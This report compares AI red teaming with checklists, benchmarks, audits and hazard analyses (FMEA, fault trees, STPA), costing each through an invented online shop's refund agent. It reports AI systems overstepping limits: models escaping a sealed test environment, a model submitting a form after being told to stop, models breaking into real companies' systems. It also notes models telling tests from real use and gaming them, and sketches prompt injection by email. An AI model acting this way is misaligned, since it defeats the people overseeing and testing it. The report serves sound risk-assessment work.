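# Red teaming compared with other ways of identifying AI risks: cost, expertise and what each method finds

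## What red teaming is, what the alternatives are, and how to count their cost

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or do harm so that its makers can fix the faults. It is one method of risk identification, which means finding out what could go wrong with a system. Developers, companies that deploy AI and regulators can also go through a checklist, study the design on paper, run a standard test, commission an audit, watch real users or investigate past failures. These methods differ in the money, time, skill and access they need, and in the faults they can reveal.

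The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk identification as "finding, recognising, and describing risks". Risk analysis and evaluation come afterwards, to establish how large a risk is and whether it is acceptable. A team that unexpectedly finds a chatbot reading out another customer's address has identified a new risk, whereas a team counting how often a chatbot gives out bomb-making instructions is measuring one it already knows about.

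The same exercise can do both jobs, which is why people confuse them. Bengio and colleagues list bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report faults) under identification but red teaming under analysis and evaluation, although red teams also discover faults. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a shift in red teaming from qualitative findings towards measuring attack success rates, the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as successful. They argue that if one jailbreak (an input that makes a model give help its rules forbid) works 65% of the time and another 40%, this doesn't show that the first is the better attack, since the two tests may have used different forbidden requests, different definitions of success or a different number of tries. A more basic limit for identification is that neither percentage gives any information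 about a failure that nobody thought to try for.

The running example in this report is an invented online shop that puts an AI agent in charge of its customer mailbox. The agent reads each email, looks up the order in the shop's database and issues refunds of up to $100 immediately. Larger refunds need a human clerk's approval. The shop wrote the agent's instructions but rents the underlying language model from a developer, and it has a limited budget for finding out what could go wrong.

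### A borrowed term with no settled meaning

The "red" in red teaming comes from a tabletop war game. The Prussian army adopted the game in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). In the RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. The idea spread to computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. Hardly anyone in AI used the term before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

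Most exercises on generative AI follow the four steps set out in *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025): gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, then analyse the evidence to fix the faults and test later models. There is little agreement beyond these steps. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...", and added that the testers "most often" use adversarial methods, which allows for other methods too. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six real exercises and 104 research papers and found no consensus on what the activity covers, who should do it or what counts as success. It concluded that offering red teaming as the answer to every regulatory worry "verges on security theater".

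One disagreement about the definition of red teaming is whether it must be adversarial. At a workshop held in December 2024 by CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre, participants generally agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods. Some practitioners disagree, because the term has come to include safety tests in which nobody plays an attacker. People also use it for capability elicitation, which is testing to learn what a system can do.

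Majumdar and colleagues instead object that red teaming began as a way to challenge a whole plan, including the decision to go ahead with it, but in AI has narrowed to attacking a finished model. For the refund agent, the older kind of red team would start by asking whether software should pay out money based on an email.

Another question is whose harm counts. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners and found that professional background shaped whether they treated red teaming as exploration or as classification. The researchers also argue that picturing a malicious adversary leads people to overlook everyday and structural harms, such as worse treatment of some dialects. The interviews in *Organization Matters* (2025) show a similar split. Staff at outsourcing firms described simulated attacks aimed at technical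 risks, while a risk manager described something closer to content moderation done in advance.

The instructions given to a red team limit what it finds, which matters to anyone paying for one. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from "make the AI behave badly" to a single named risk with its own subcategories. They then ran 22,500 simulated attacks, using the same attacking model and method throughout and varying only the instructions and the targets. The wording measurably affected the results. Instructions with examples of harm were associated with higher attack success rates, and instructions with explicit definitions of harm were associated with lower ones. Customers therefore learn very little from hearing that a company red-teamed its system unless the company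 also discloses the instructions.

A standard may eventually settle what "red teaming" means. ISO/IEC (2025), the joint programme of two international standards bodies, registered a project in April 2025 for a specification on AI red teaming that includes definitions. Meanwhile, the narrow sense, a deliberate attempt to make the system fail or do harm, is the useful one for comparing methods. A definition that also covered audits and user tests would include the alternatives to which red teaming is being compared.

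### The alternatives

Automated red teaming uses software, usually another AI model, to write and run the attacks, while people choose the target and interpret the results. The shop could use it to send its agent thousands of hostile emails overnight.

A checklist is a fixed list of questions or known risks that a team goes through for its own system. Many checklists are based on risk taxonomies, which are published catalogues of harms sorted into categories. The shop's own staff could work through a short checklist without attacking the system.

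A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule, run the same way on every model. This lets a buyer compare models, but the questions aren't tailored to the refund agent, as a red team's can be.

Hazard analysis is a step-by-step study of how a system's design could lead to harm, and it can begin before the system exists. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list each component's possible failures, their effects and their severity. In fault tree analysis (FTA), they start from one bad outcome, such as a refund paid to a thief, and work back to the combinations of events that could cause it. In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts map who or what controls each part of the system, then ask how each control action could become unsafe.

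In an audit, an independent party checks a system, or the organisation behind it, against claims or standards. An auditor of the refund agent might read the payment records and find out who is allowed to change the $100 limit, without ever emailing the agent.

In user trials and field tests, recruited volunteers or a small group of real customers use the system for ordinary tasks, without trying to break it, while testers watch what happens. In an incident review, investigators work backwards from past failures in their own system or someone else's.

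### Five kinds of emergent vulnerability

An emergent vulnerability is an unintended weakness that arises from training, from a new ability, or from the way parts and people interact. Five kinds are worth distinguishing because each requires a different test to expose it.

*Weakness to hostile inputs* is the kind most people associate with red teaming. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Microsoft AI Red Team, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's emails. A scammer sends an email containing a prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material the AI system reads, which it then follows as if they came from its user. The refund agent is exposed in the same way, since anyone with its address can write to it.

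*Unexpected capabilities* are things a system can do that its makers had not planned for. They can defeat a sealed test environment, because its design relies on assumptions about what the model inside can't do. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models then reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

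*Unintended behaviour in ordinary use* involves no attacker. The AI developer Anthropic found that its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted an online form after being told to stop before submitting it, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Similarly, the refund agent might pay a customer who had only asked how refunds work.

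*Faults of interaction between parts and people* arise when each part does roughly what its owner expects but the combination fails. Anthropic's July 2026 report describes a test in which Claude models were set to break into fictional computer systems and told that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The models mistook real companies for part of the exercise and broke into the systems of three of them. CSET points out that testing a language model alone will not expose failures in how it interacts with the services around it. In the shop, the clerk might approve large refunds on sight, believing that the agent has already checked them, while the agent's instructions leave the checking to the clerk.

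*Harms that build up slowly over many users* are invisible in any single conversation. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite research in which language models assigned lower-prestige jobs and harsher criminal judgments to speakers of African-American English. If the refund agent turned down customers who write in one dialect slightly more often than other customers, each refusal might look defensible, and the pattern would appear only across thousands of them.

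The kinds overlap. In another case in the Tribune report, a Claude model hit an error in a university's scientific tool, found a weakness in one of the tool's scripts and used it to run commands on the server. This was unintended behaviour in ordinary use, and also an unexpected capability to anyone who hadn't known the model could do it.

In September 2023, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, held a one-day workshop to advise the UK government on which AI risks red teaming can identify. Hicks, Guest and colleagues (2023) report in *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* that the participants found red teaming useful for known and medium-term risks but weak at identifying unknown or chronic ones. They regarded it as one tool among several and advised against building legal mandates around it.

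The workshop's conclusion is expert opinion from a discussion, was not tested in a trial, and predates most AI agents that act on live systems. The half about chronic risks looks plausible, since a red team that works for a week cannot observe harm that builds up over a year. The half about unknown risks is harder to assess, because a risk can be known in general but not in detail. Prompt injection is a known risk, for example, but nobody knows in advance which hidden sentence will work on the refund agent. A red team that finds the sentence has found an unknown fault in a known category, which is a smaller achievement than discovering a category. Feffer and colleagues' 2024 case studies are evidence against dismissing red teaming altogether, since in all six exercises the red team exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The workshop's conclusion is therefore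 a hypothesis that needs to be tested separately for each kind of risk.

### The cost account

Published costs are scarce. None of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied in 2024 had a complete published cost in money. Developers tended to disclose what they paid crowdworkers but not what they spent on experts and computing. Anyone comparing methods therefore has to add up the costs themselves, in six categories.

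Person-hours should be counted first and sorted by skill, because an hour from a payment-fraud specialist is not equivalent to an hour from a temporary worker. Elapsed time should be counted separately from person-hours. The engagements in the 2026 review by Feffer and colleagues lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks, while two of the 2024 case studies describe red teaming that lasted six or seven months before release. A company that must launch within two weeks cannot do the longer kind, whatever its budget. Computing is usually the easiest expense to read off a bill.

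Access means what the tester may see. With black-box access, a tester sees only inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its training data and records. The shop can show a tester its own database and instructions, but not the weights of a model it rents. Outside testers often have to negotiate for access and may not get it.

People often forget to count the work of sorting results. Software that hunts for faults also reports things that are not faults, and a person has to read every report. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) gives figures for ordinary program code. To confirm the 39 real vulnerabilities that a tool named Creed could find, a reviewer would have to read up to 310 reports, or about eight per real vulnerability. If each report takes fifteen minutes, that is about two hours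 of skilled time per vulnerability before any repair. A rival tool, VulTrial, needed only 3.3 readings per real vulnerability, but it found 21 of them.

The last item to count is harm or leakage caused by the test itself. In the worst of Anthropic's three incidents, the model got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, 15 real systems downloaded and ran malicious code that a model had published. Anthropic had to review 141,006 test runs to find the three incidents, and that labour should be counted too. Majumdar and colleagues point out that red teamers can also suffer psychologically from long exposure to harmful material. A written record of successful attacks also helps attackers if it leaks.

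With the entries added up, the obvious summary is cost per distinct finding:

cost per distinct finding = total cost ÷ number of distinct findings

A distinct finding is a fault counted once, however many test attempts exposed it. Suppose the shop pays $12,000 for a week of red teaming, and 60 attacks succeed but expose only 12 different faults. The cost is then $1,000 per distinct finding. A vendor might quote $200 per successful attack, but that figure is misleading because it counts the same faults repeatedly.

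Even cost per distinct finding misleads in two ways. First, it ignores severity. Suppose the shop's staff also spend $600 of their time on a checklist and find six gaps, among them a missing notice that customers are writing to a machine, at $100 per finding. The shop then spends another $12,000 on a second week of red teaming, which finds only two new faults, at $6,000 each. The second week costs sixty times as much per finding as the checklist, but one of its faults is an email that makes the agent pay $90 to a stranger, as often as the stranger likes. A thousand such emails would cost the shop $90,000. Second, an average hides how much more the later findings cost. Red teaming cost about $1,700 per finding over both weeks, but $6,000 per finding in the second week.

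Real results show the same pattern. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) had AI models search the core of Windows for bugs and estimated the bounty each bug would earn, a rough stand-in for severity. Grok found 25 distinct bugs worth an estimated $57,500. DeepSeek found only 19, but they were worth an estimated $68,000, and its search cost about a twentieth as much.

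Grok's bugs also became harder to find. Its search cost about $4,100 in all, and if each third of the effort cost the same, the price of a new bug rose like this:

| Stretch of Grok's search | New distinct bugs | Cost per new bug |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 18 | $76 |
| Second third | 6 | $228 |
| Last third | 1 | $1,367 |
| Whole search | 25 | $164 |

A rising cost per finding can mean that one searcher has reached the limit of what it can find, even though the system still has many faults. Another model, Sol, found 4.6 times as many bugs as Grok for about the same money. Someone who saw only Grok's results might have concluded that the code was nearly clean.

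## Checklists, risk lists and fixed tests as a first pass

A team with little money can start with a published list of risks. For each entry, the team asks how the risk could occur in its own system, then records a fault, a reason not to worry, or "unknown". This requires no attack tools or access to the model's weights, and a small company can finish a short list in a day.

Lists vary greatly in length. OWASP, a volunteer community for software security, publishes a top ten of security risks for applications that use language models. Its August 2026 edition (OWASP, 2026) is for developers, system architects and security staff, and includes attack scenarios and countermeasures. The generative AI profile from NIST, the US standards agency, covers a wider range with twelve risks, including harmful bias and people's over-reliance on AI. The MIT AI Risk Repository gathers more than a thousand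 risks from dozens of earlier frameworks. That is too many to work through for a refund agent, but a team can search the database for entries about similar systems. Impact-assessment forms mostly ask open questions about what the system is for, whom it affects, what could go wrong for them and who approved it.

It is debatable whether a checklist identifies risks at all. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They class risk taxonomies as a way to identify risks, but checklists as a way to judge whether a risk is acceptable. They strongly recommend taxonomies and only "encourage" checklists. Their classification fits an item such as "Have you encrypted the database?", because whoever wrote the list had already identified the risk. It fits open-ended items less well, because a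 team that has to explain how a stranger's email could make the agent act against the shop may well find a fault that nobody had noticed.

### Filling in the rows

The shop needs three people to work through the list: the engineer who wrote the agent's instructions and knows what its database login permits, a clerk who knows how customers cheat, and a manager who can delay the launch. None of them has to be an AI specialist, but someone must put the list's headings into plain language. Madaio, Chen and colleagues warn in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* that general-purpose resources can lack the relevance or specificity that people need to use them. The heading "excessive agency", for example, means little to a clerk until someone rephrases it as "What can the agent do that refunds don't require?"

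According to SC Media, prompt injection is still first on the OWASP list, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. The first four rows below use OWASP headings, and the last uses one from the NIST profile. The answers are invented.

| Heading | Question for the refund agent | Answer | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Can text in an email make the agent pay someone it shouldn't? | Unknown. Nobody has tried. | Give this to a red team |
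| Sensitive information disclosure | Can one customer obtain another's details? | Yes. The agent looks up any order number without checking who sent the email. | Match the sender to the order |
| Excessive agency | What can the agent do that refunds don't require? | Its login can change delivery addresses. | Remove that permission |
| Unbounded consumption | Can someone run up the shop's computing bill? | Yes. One sender can write any number of emails. | Set an hourly limit per sender |
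| Harmful bias | Does the agent refuse some groups more often? | Unknown. The shop keeps no record of refusals. | Start recording them and review after three months |

The three faults in the middle were found by reading settings and could be fixed by the evening. The shop can also use the two unknowns to decide where to spend money on other methods.

The easy rows are easy because they concern the software around the model. According to Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the OWASP project leads used to aim for a model that nobody can fool and now aim for an application in which a successful attack does limited damage. A checklist suits the new goal because an engineer can confirm by inspection that the agent has no permission to change addresses, but not that the model resists every hostile email.

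The bias row will need more thought once the records exist. Madaio, Stark and colleagues, in *AI Fairness Checklist*, point out that people belong to overlapping groups and that considering each group separately can hide a harm. The shop might find no bias when it compares customers by age alone or by dialect alone, even though the agent treats older speakers of one dialect badly.

### An official price for a risk assessment

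California provides an unusually detailed estimate of what self-assessment costs. Its privacy regulations on risk assessments took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) explains. They oblige many businesses to assess certain uses of personal data, such as selling it or letting software make significant decisions about people. (A refund on a pair of shoes probably isn't a significant decision. The examples that the regulator gave were loans, housing, jobs and the like.)

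Before it could adopt the rules, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) had to estimate their economic effect. After talking to people in the industry, it settled on 120 hours of work for a firm's first assessment. It couldn't tell how office staff, compliance officers and lawyers would share the work, so it averaged their hourly wages of $25.91, $42.67 and $100.61:

120 hours × $56.40 = $6,768 per firm

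In later years it expected costs of 15% to 30% of the first year's, or roughly $1,000 to $2,000 per firm.

These figures don't cover the full cost of finding out what could go wrong. The agency counted only the extra organising and record-keeping, because existing law already required firms to weigh the benefits and harms of what they do with data. It described complete assessments as "typically months-long processes involving multiple employees" and acknowledged that they would cost significantly more. For a firm that has never thought about its risks, $6,768 is therefore a minimum.

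Business groups thought even the minimum was too low. In comments published by CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, they objected that the wage rates left out overtime and other expenses that add 30% or more. With that correction, the paperwork would cost about $8,800. The agency also left out months of work, which matters more than the correction.

For comparison, the agency estimated that a cybersecurity audit would take 750 to 1,250 hours, or $56,250 to $362,500 depending on the size of the firm. The shop's own checklist, in the earlier example, uses $600 of staff time. At California's average wage, that covers a little over ten hours, enough for three people to spend half a day on a short list.

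The California Privacy Protection Agency later shortened the form. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* cuts the estimated time by 10%, from 120 hours to 108, partly because firms no longer have to explain how their safeguards address specific harms. That explanation was worth the time, because writing it can reveal gaps in the safeguards. Suppose the shop lists "theft through false refunds" as a harm and "human approval" as a safeguard. Both entries are accurate, but someone who has to explain how approval prevents the theft will notice that the clerk reviews only refunds above $100, so a $90 theft would go unchecked.

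### Whether forms help people notice problems

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether datasheets help engineers notice ethical problems. A datasheet records why and how someone collected a dataset, what it contains and what it is suitable for. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) had proposed them as a way to reduce unwanted bias and help people choose suitable data. Boyd gave engineers an unfamiliar set of training data for face recognition, gave only some of them a datasheet, and asked them all to think aloud as they worked. The engineers with datasheets noticed ethical problems earlier and more often, and they relied heavily on the datasheets when working out what a problem involved.

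The study was small. Mishra (2021), in slides for a university course, reports that it included 23 engineers and that all but one of those who received a datasheet opened it. Engineers who know that a researcher is listening may also read more carefully than usual. The result is still encouraging, because people often complain that nobody reads documentation.

But Boyd tested people who read a completed form, not people who filled one in. The finding is a good reason for the shop to read any documentation the developer supplies with the rented model. It is weaker evidence that the shop's staff will discover anything by filling in a form themselves.

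Research on filling in forms is mostly about what practitioners want. Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies for *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020). They interviewed some of them, drafted a checklist covering six stages of a system's life, with six to fourteen items per stage, and then ran 27 workshops of 90 minutes each. In the first round, participants marked the items that would be especially easy or difficult for their teams. The researchers found that fairness work often depended on a few passionate individuals acting without any set process. Practitioners thought a checklist could give those individuals some backing if it fitted the team's existing work and the organisation supported it. The study did not measure whether teams with the checklist found more faults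 than teams without it.

Older industries have used checklists with mixed results. Madaio and colleagues describe how a series of airline crashes in the 1980s led researchers to study pre-flight checklists. Pilots were missing critical actions because they skipped items, or ran several together, when they thought another check already covered them. The lists often came from the aircraft manufacturer, and airlines seldom adapted them. One remedy was requiring the co-pilot to read each item aloud and the pilot to confirm it.

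AI risks are seldom settled enough for a checklist like aviation's, which reminds a trained crew of steps that everyone agrees on. Madaio and colleagues see a closer model in structural engineering, where a checklist makes sure the right people have met and talked about risks, including ones nobody could list in advance. If the benefit comes from that discussion, the shop should fill in its rows at a meeting rather than send the form round by email.

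The shop should also be careful about letting a language model fill in the form. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) explores a related use, in which models fill in details about a dataset, such as how it was collected and what social biases it may carry. This could save many hours of copying from one document to another. But the shop's documents don't record that clerks approve large refunds on sight, so a model working from them would leave that out. A person who filled in the form by talking to staff might hear about it from a clerk.

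### How to recognise box-ticking

Some checklists make box-ticking almost inevitable. Madaio and colleagues found that most AI ethics checklists used yes-or-no questions. They quote one about whether the company has a process for classifying and assessing risks, and a company can truthfully answer yes to it without naming any risks.

California's rules offer some protection against this. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Final Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains that a firm must describe its purposes and expected benefits in specific terms. It must name the people who supplied the information, except lawyers giving legal advice. Someone with a say in whether the activity goes ahead must review and approve the assessment. The firm must update the assessment within 45 days of a material change.

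A reader can turn these requirements into checks on any completed form. One check is whether an entry could describe some other system if the company's name were covered up. "We protect customer data with appropriate measures" could describe a hospital's system or a dating app's, while "The agent looks up any order number without checking who sent the email" suggests that someone examined this one. The reader can also check who took part. If the form lists two lawyers and no clerk, nobody who handles refunds was involved. Another check is the date, because a form that predates the current version of the model describes a different system.

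Real systems have faults and open questions, so twenty rows without a single "no" or "unknown" also suggest that somebody ran the items together, as the pilots did. The most informative check is to ask what the company changed because of the form. None of this proves carelessness, since a simple system may need only a short, dull form. An outside assessor would also ask to see the evidence behind a few of the rows.

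### Benchmarks, the automated counterpart

A benchmark replaces the meeting with an automated test. Most of the expense is in paying people who know the subject to write the tasks and decide what counts as a correct result. After that, anyone can run the same test on a new model for the price of the computing.

The price of running a test varies widely. Long, demanding searches like Grok's $4,100 hunt for Windows bugs are at the expensive end, and a test made of short questions costs far less per run.

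The shop could build its own small benchmark. If a clerk picks 300 old emails at random and spends five minutes recording the right outcome for each, the work takes 25 hours and costs about $650 at California's wage for office staff. If the agent costs five cents per email to run, each repeat of the test costs $15. The shop can afford to repeat it every time the developer updates the model, since an update may make a well-behaved agent start making mistakes without anyone noticing.

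A perfect score would be less reassuring than it looks. Suppose the agent mishandles one ordinary email in a thousand. The chance that 300 random emails contain no such failure is

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

so the test would miss the fault about three times in four. Put the other way round, 300 passes without a failure are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to about 1%. For a shop that receives 2,000 emails a week, that could mean 20 mistakes a week. And old emails, from the days when clerks read everything, will contain hardly any attacks aimed at an AI agent.

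Public benchmarks can suffer from contamination and saturation. Contamination happens when test questions end up in a model's training data, so the model may recall answers instead of working them out. Saturation happens when the best models all score close to the maximum, so their scores no longer distinguish them. The shop's emails avoid contamination as long as they stay private. Saturation matters less to the shop, because a test that the agent now passes every time can still show if the agent later gets worse.

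Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Fixed tests are particularly vulnerable to this because they look the same every time.

### Weaknesses that nobody has recorded

A checklist can include only the risks its writers knew about, however diligently a team fills it in. Prompt injection got its name in September 2022, so a 2021 checklist could not have listed it under that name. Today's checklists likewise lack the risks that people will discover next year. Benchmarks are more limited still, because their designers must specify the task and the correct result in advance.

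List-makers can cover more incidents that haven't happened yet by writing broader headings. "Excessive agency" covers many of them, and "unexpected harm" would cover them all. But the broader the heading, the less it helps anyone decide where to look. Narrow headings are more specific, but people write them only for problems they already suspect. For example, a row on whether the clerk believes the agent has checked large refunds would have caught the misunderstanding described earlier between the clerk and the agent, but nobody would have thought to include it.

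A list also covers only risks within its subject. OWASP's ten headings don't include discrimination because the list is about security. A shop that used only that list could complete every row without checking for discrimination by dialect.

Defenders of lists can reply that new kinds of failure are rare. Most companies deploy similar agents on similar models, and most of what goes wrong may already have gone wrong somewhere else. The 2026 OWASP list provides some evidence for this. It was the first edition to draw on real security incidents, 7,714 of them according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), and the top two risks kept their places. Superblocks reports that the incidents pushed misinformation and unbounded consumption, which rank further down, higher than the experts' vote alone would have, although the vote still counted for three-quarters of the ranking. This suggests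 the experts had misjudged how common some known risks were, which is a smaller mistake than missing a risk altogether.

The evidence is weaker than the number of incidents suggests. The ten headings are so broad that almost any incident can fit under one of them. The collection also contains only what people recognised as security incidents, which leaves out slow harms such as biased refusals. A fairer test would sort this year's incidents into last year's list by strict definitions and count how many were left over. Until someone does that, the reply is plausible but untested for common security faults in ordinary products. That is enough to justify using the list first, since it takes so little effort.

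A checklist can miss even a known risk if someone fills in the wrong answer. Any sensible checklist for the Anthropic test that reached real companies' systems would have included a question about whether the environment was cut off from the internet. Anthropic had told the models that it was, so whoever filled in the checklist would probably have confidently answered yes, and somebody had to try the connection to find the fault.

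## Structured hazard analysis: FMEA, fault trees and STPA

A hazard analysis starts from the design of the team's own system, so it can find a fault that no published list contains, such as the misunderstanding between the shop's clerk and its agent.

The team needs people who know the system and have time to talk to one another. It doesn't need attack tools or model weights.

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports that industry uses more than a hundred such techniques. The most common are failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis (FTA), which both grew out of mid-twentieth-century military and space programmes. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, began developing systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) in the early 2000s because the older methods worked poorly for software.

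### FMEA: one function at a time

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, set out the steps of an FMEA. The team lists everything the system has to do. For each function it asks how that function could fail, what the effect would be, what would cause the failure and how anyone would notice. It scores three of the answers from 1 to 10 and multiplies them:

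risk priority number = severity × occurrence × difficulty of detection

The team then deals with the highest numbers first. Part of an FMEA for the refund agent might look like this, with invented scores:

| Function | Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the email | Agent follows instructions hidden in the text | 8 | 6 | 8 | 384 |
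| Look up the order | Agent opens another customer's order | 6 | 3 | 4 | 72 |
| Pay a small refund | Agent pays twice after a time-out | 4 | 5 | 2 | 40 |
| Pass a large refund to the clerk | Agent sends no request | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 |

The last scale is easy to get backwards. Rismani and colleagues word it as the likelihood of detection, from least to most likely, although a high priority number is supposed to mean a high risk. A team that followed that wording would give well-hidden faults low scores. In the table, the double payment would then rank first at 180, and the hidden instructions would drop to 144.

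Multiplying the ratings can also give very different failures the same score. A disaster with a severity of 10 that is rare and easy to notice (10 × 2 × 2) scores 40, the same as the double payment. A sensible team therefore also checks the severity column on its own.

The occurrence scores are the weakest part. Nobody can say how often hidden instructions will fool an agent that hasn't been deployed, the way an engineer who has replaced thousands of tyres can say how often they burst. One of the 30 practitioners whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed complained about this kind of scoring: "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". Another pointed out that a large model is hard to divide into functions because its abilities are spread across the whole network.

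The clerk's misunderstanding doesn't appear in the table. The last row concerns an agent that sends no request, but the agent in the shop sends its request correctly and on time, so an analyst going through the functions one by one would find nothing wrong. Practitioners in the interviews noticed the same gap and said that FMEA gave them no systematic way to think about how people and the system interact.

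### Fault trees: backwards from one bad outcome

Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis (FTA) in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. The analyst writes one bad outcome at the top of a page, puts the events that could cause it underneath, and joins them with AND or OR. The analyst then does the same for each of those events, down to basic events that need no further explanation. The last step is to find the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events enough to cause the outcome.

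Suppose the top event is "the shop pays a thief more than $100". For this to happen, the agent has to recommend the refund AND the clerk has to approve it. The agent might recommend it because the email contains hidden instructions OR because the thief quotes a real customer's order number. The clerk might approve it without looking at the delivery record OR after looking at a record that is wrong. Each cause of the recommendation can combine with each cause of the approval, so the tree has four minimal cut sets of two events each.

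For refunds of $100 or less, the clerk's half of the tree disappears. Each cut set then contains a single event, so one mistake by the agent is enough to cause the top event. Fault trees are good at exposing such single points of failure.

An analyst who has probabilities can put them into the tree. If the agent wrongly recommends one fraudulent claim in 50, and the clerk would independently wave through one in 20, then

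1/50 × 1/20 = 1/1,000

of the fraudulent claims succeed. But the multiplication is valid only if the clerk really does judge independently. A clerk who approves whatever the agent recommends adds no protection, and the rate goes back to one in 50. The tree looks the same in both cases.

Koessler and Schuett suspect that fault trees on their own are too simple to give much insight into catastrophic risks from AI, which involve companies, politics and society as well as broken components. The shop's tree has a small version of this problem. It contains a box for a clerk who doesn't look at the delivery record, and an analyst can add causes below it, but the procedure doesn't prompt the analyst to ask what the clerk believes.

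### STPA: who controls what

STPA treats an accident as a failure of control. A controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, gives commands to something else and receives feedback about its state. The controller uses this feedback to form a picture of what is going on, and acts on that picture. If the picture is wrong, even a competent controller can do something dangerous.

Google engineers describe a case in an article published by USENIX, a computing systems association. A Google program monitored how much computing capacity each internal service used, and lowered the quota of any service that consistently used less than its share. In 2021 the figure it received for a critical service was far too low, so it calculated a much smaller quota. The program delayed the change for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but nobody had set it up to alert anyone. The cut went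 through and caused a significant outage, even though the program had responded exactly as designed to the number it received.

A test environment at Anthropic that was supposed to be sealed turned out to have an internet connection. A similar question here is how the team would have found out that the connection was open. That is easy to ask afterwards, but an analyst using STPA asks it beforehand about every controller in the system.

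The method has four steps. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts them for AI and provides a guideline for people who have never done this kind of analysis. The fragment below applies that guideline to the refund agent.

The shop first lists the losses that would matter to the people involved. The guideline recommends listing four to six, and no more than ten. The shop's list might include money paid to people who aren't owed it, customers who never receive a refund they are owed, and private details that reach strangers. The shop then looks for hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. One hazard for the first loss is that a refund is ready for payment although nobody has compared the claim with the delivery record. As long as all the customers are honest, the shop can remain in this state for months without losing anything,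 which gives it time to notice the hazard.

The second step is to draw a diagram with the most powerful controller at the top, which in the shop is the manager. The manager sets the $100 limit and can pause the agent. The clerk is below the manager and approves or rejects large refunds. The agent is below the clerk, and it pays small refunds and prepares the large ones. The payment service is at the bottom and moves the money. Feedback travels upwards. The payment service confirms each payment to the agent, the agent sends the clerk a summary of each large claim, and the manager receives weekly totals. The diagram already shows a gap. The shop's accountant discovers fraudulent refunds weeks after they are paid, but no arrow leads from the accountant to the clerk.

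In the third step the shop takes each command in the diagram and asks how it could be unsafe. There are four possibilities:

| How a command can be unsafe | The clerk approves a large refund | The manager pauses the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | A customer with a valid claim never gets the money | The agent keeps paying a thief |
| Someone gives it in the wrong circumstances | The clerk approves a claim that nobody has compared with the delivery record | Honest claims pile up for no reason |
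| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The clerk approves before the courier has reported on the parcel | The manager waits until Monday while the thefts go on |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Doesn't apply to a single click | The manager restarts the agent before anyone has fixed the fault |

The fourth step is to explain how an unsafe command could come about. For example, the clerk might approve an unchecked claim late on a Friday, when forty large refunds are waiting. The agent's summary of the claim reads "eligible under the returns policy". The agent has compared the claim with the wording of the policy, but its instructions leave the delivery record to the clerk. The clerk takes "eligible" to mean that the agent has checked the record too, and approves the refund. A customer who received his $400 coat gets his money back by claiming that the parcel never came. The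 accountant doesn't report the fraud to the clerk, so the same thing can happen again.

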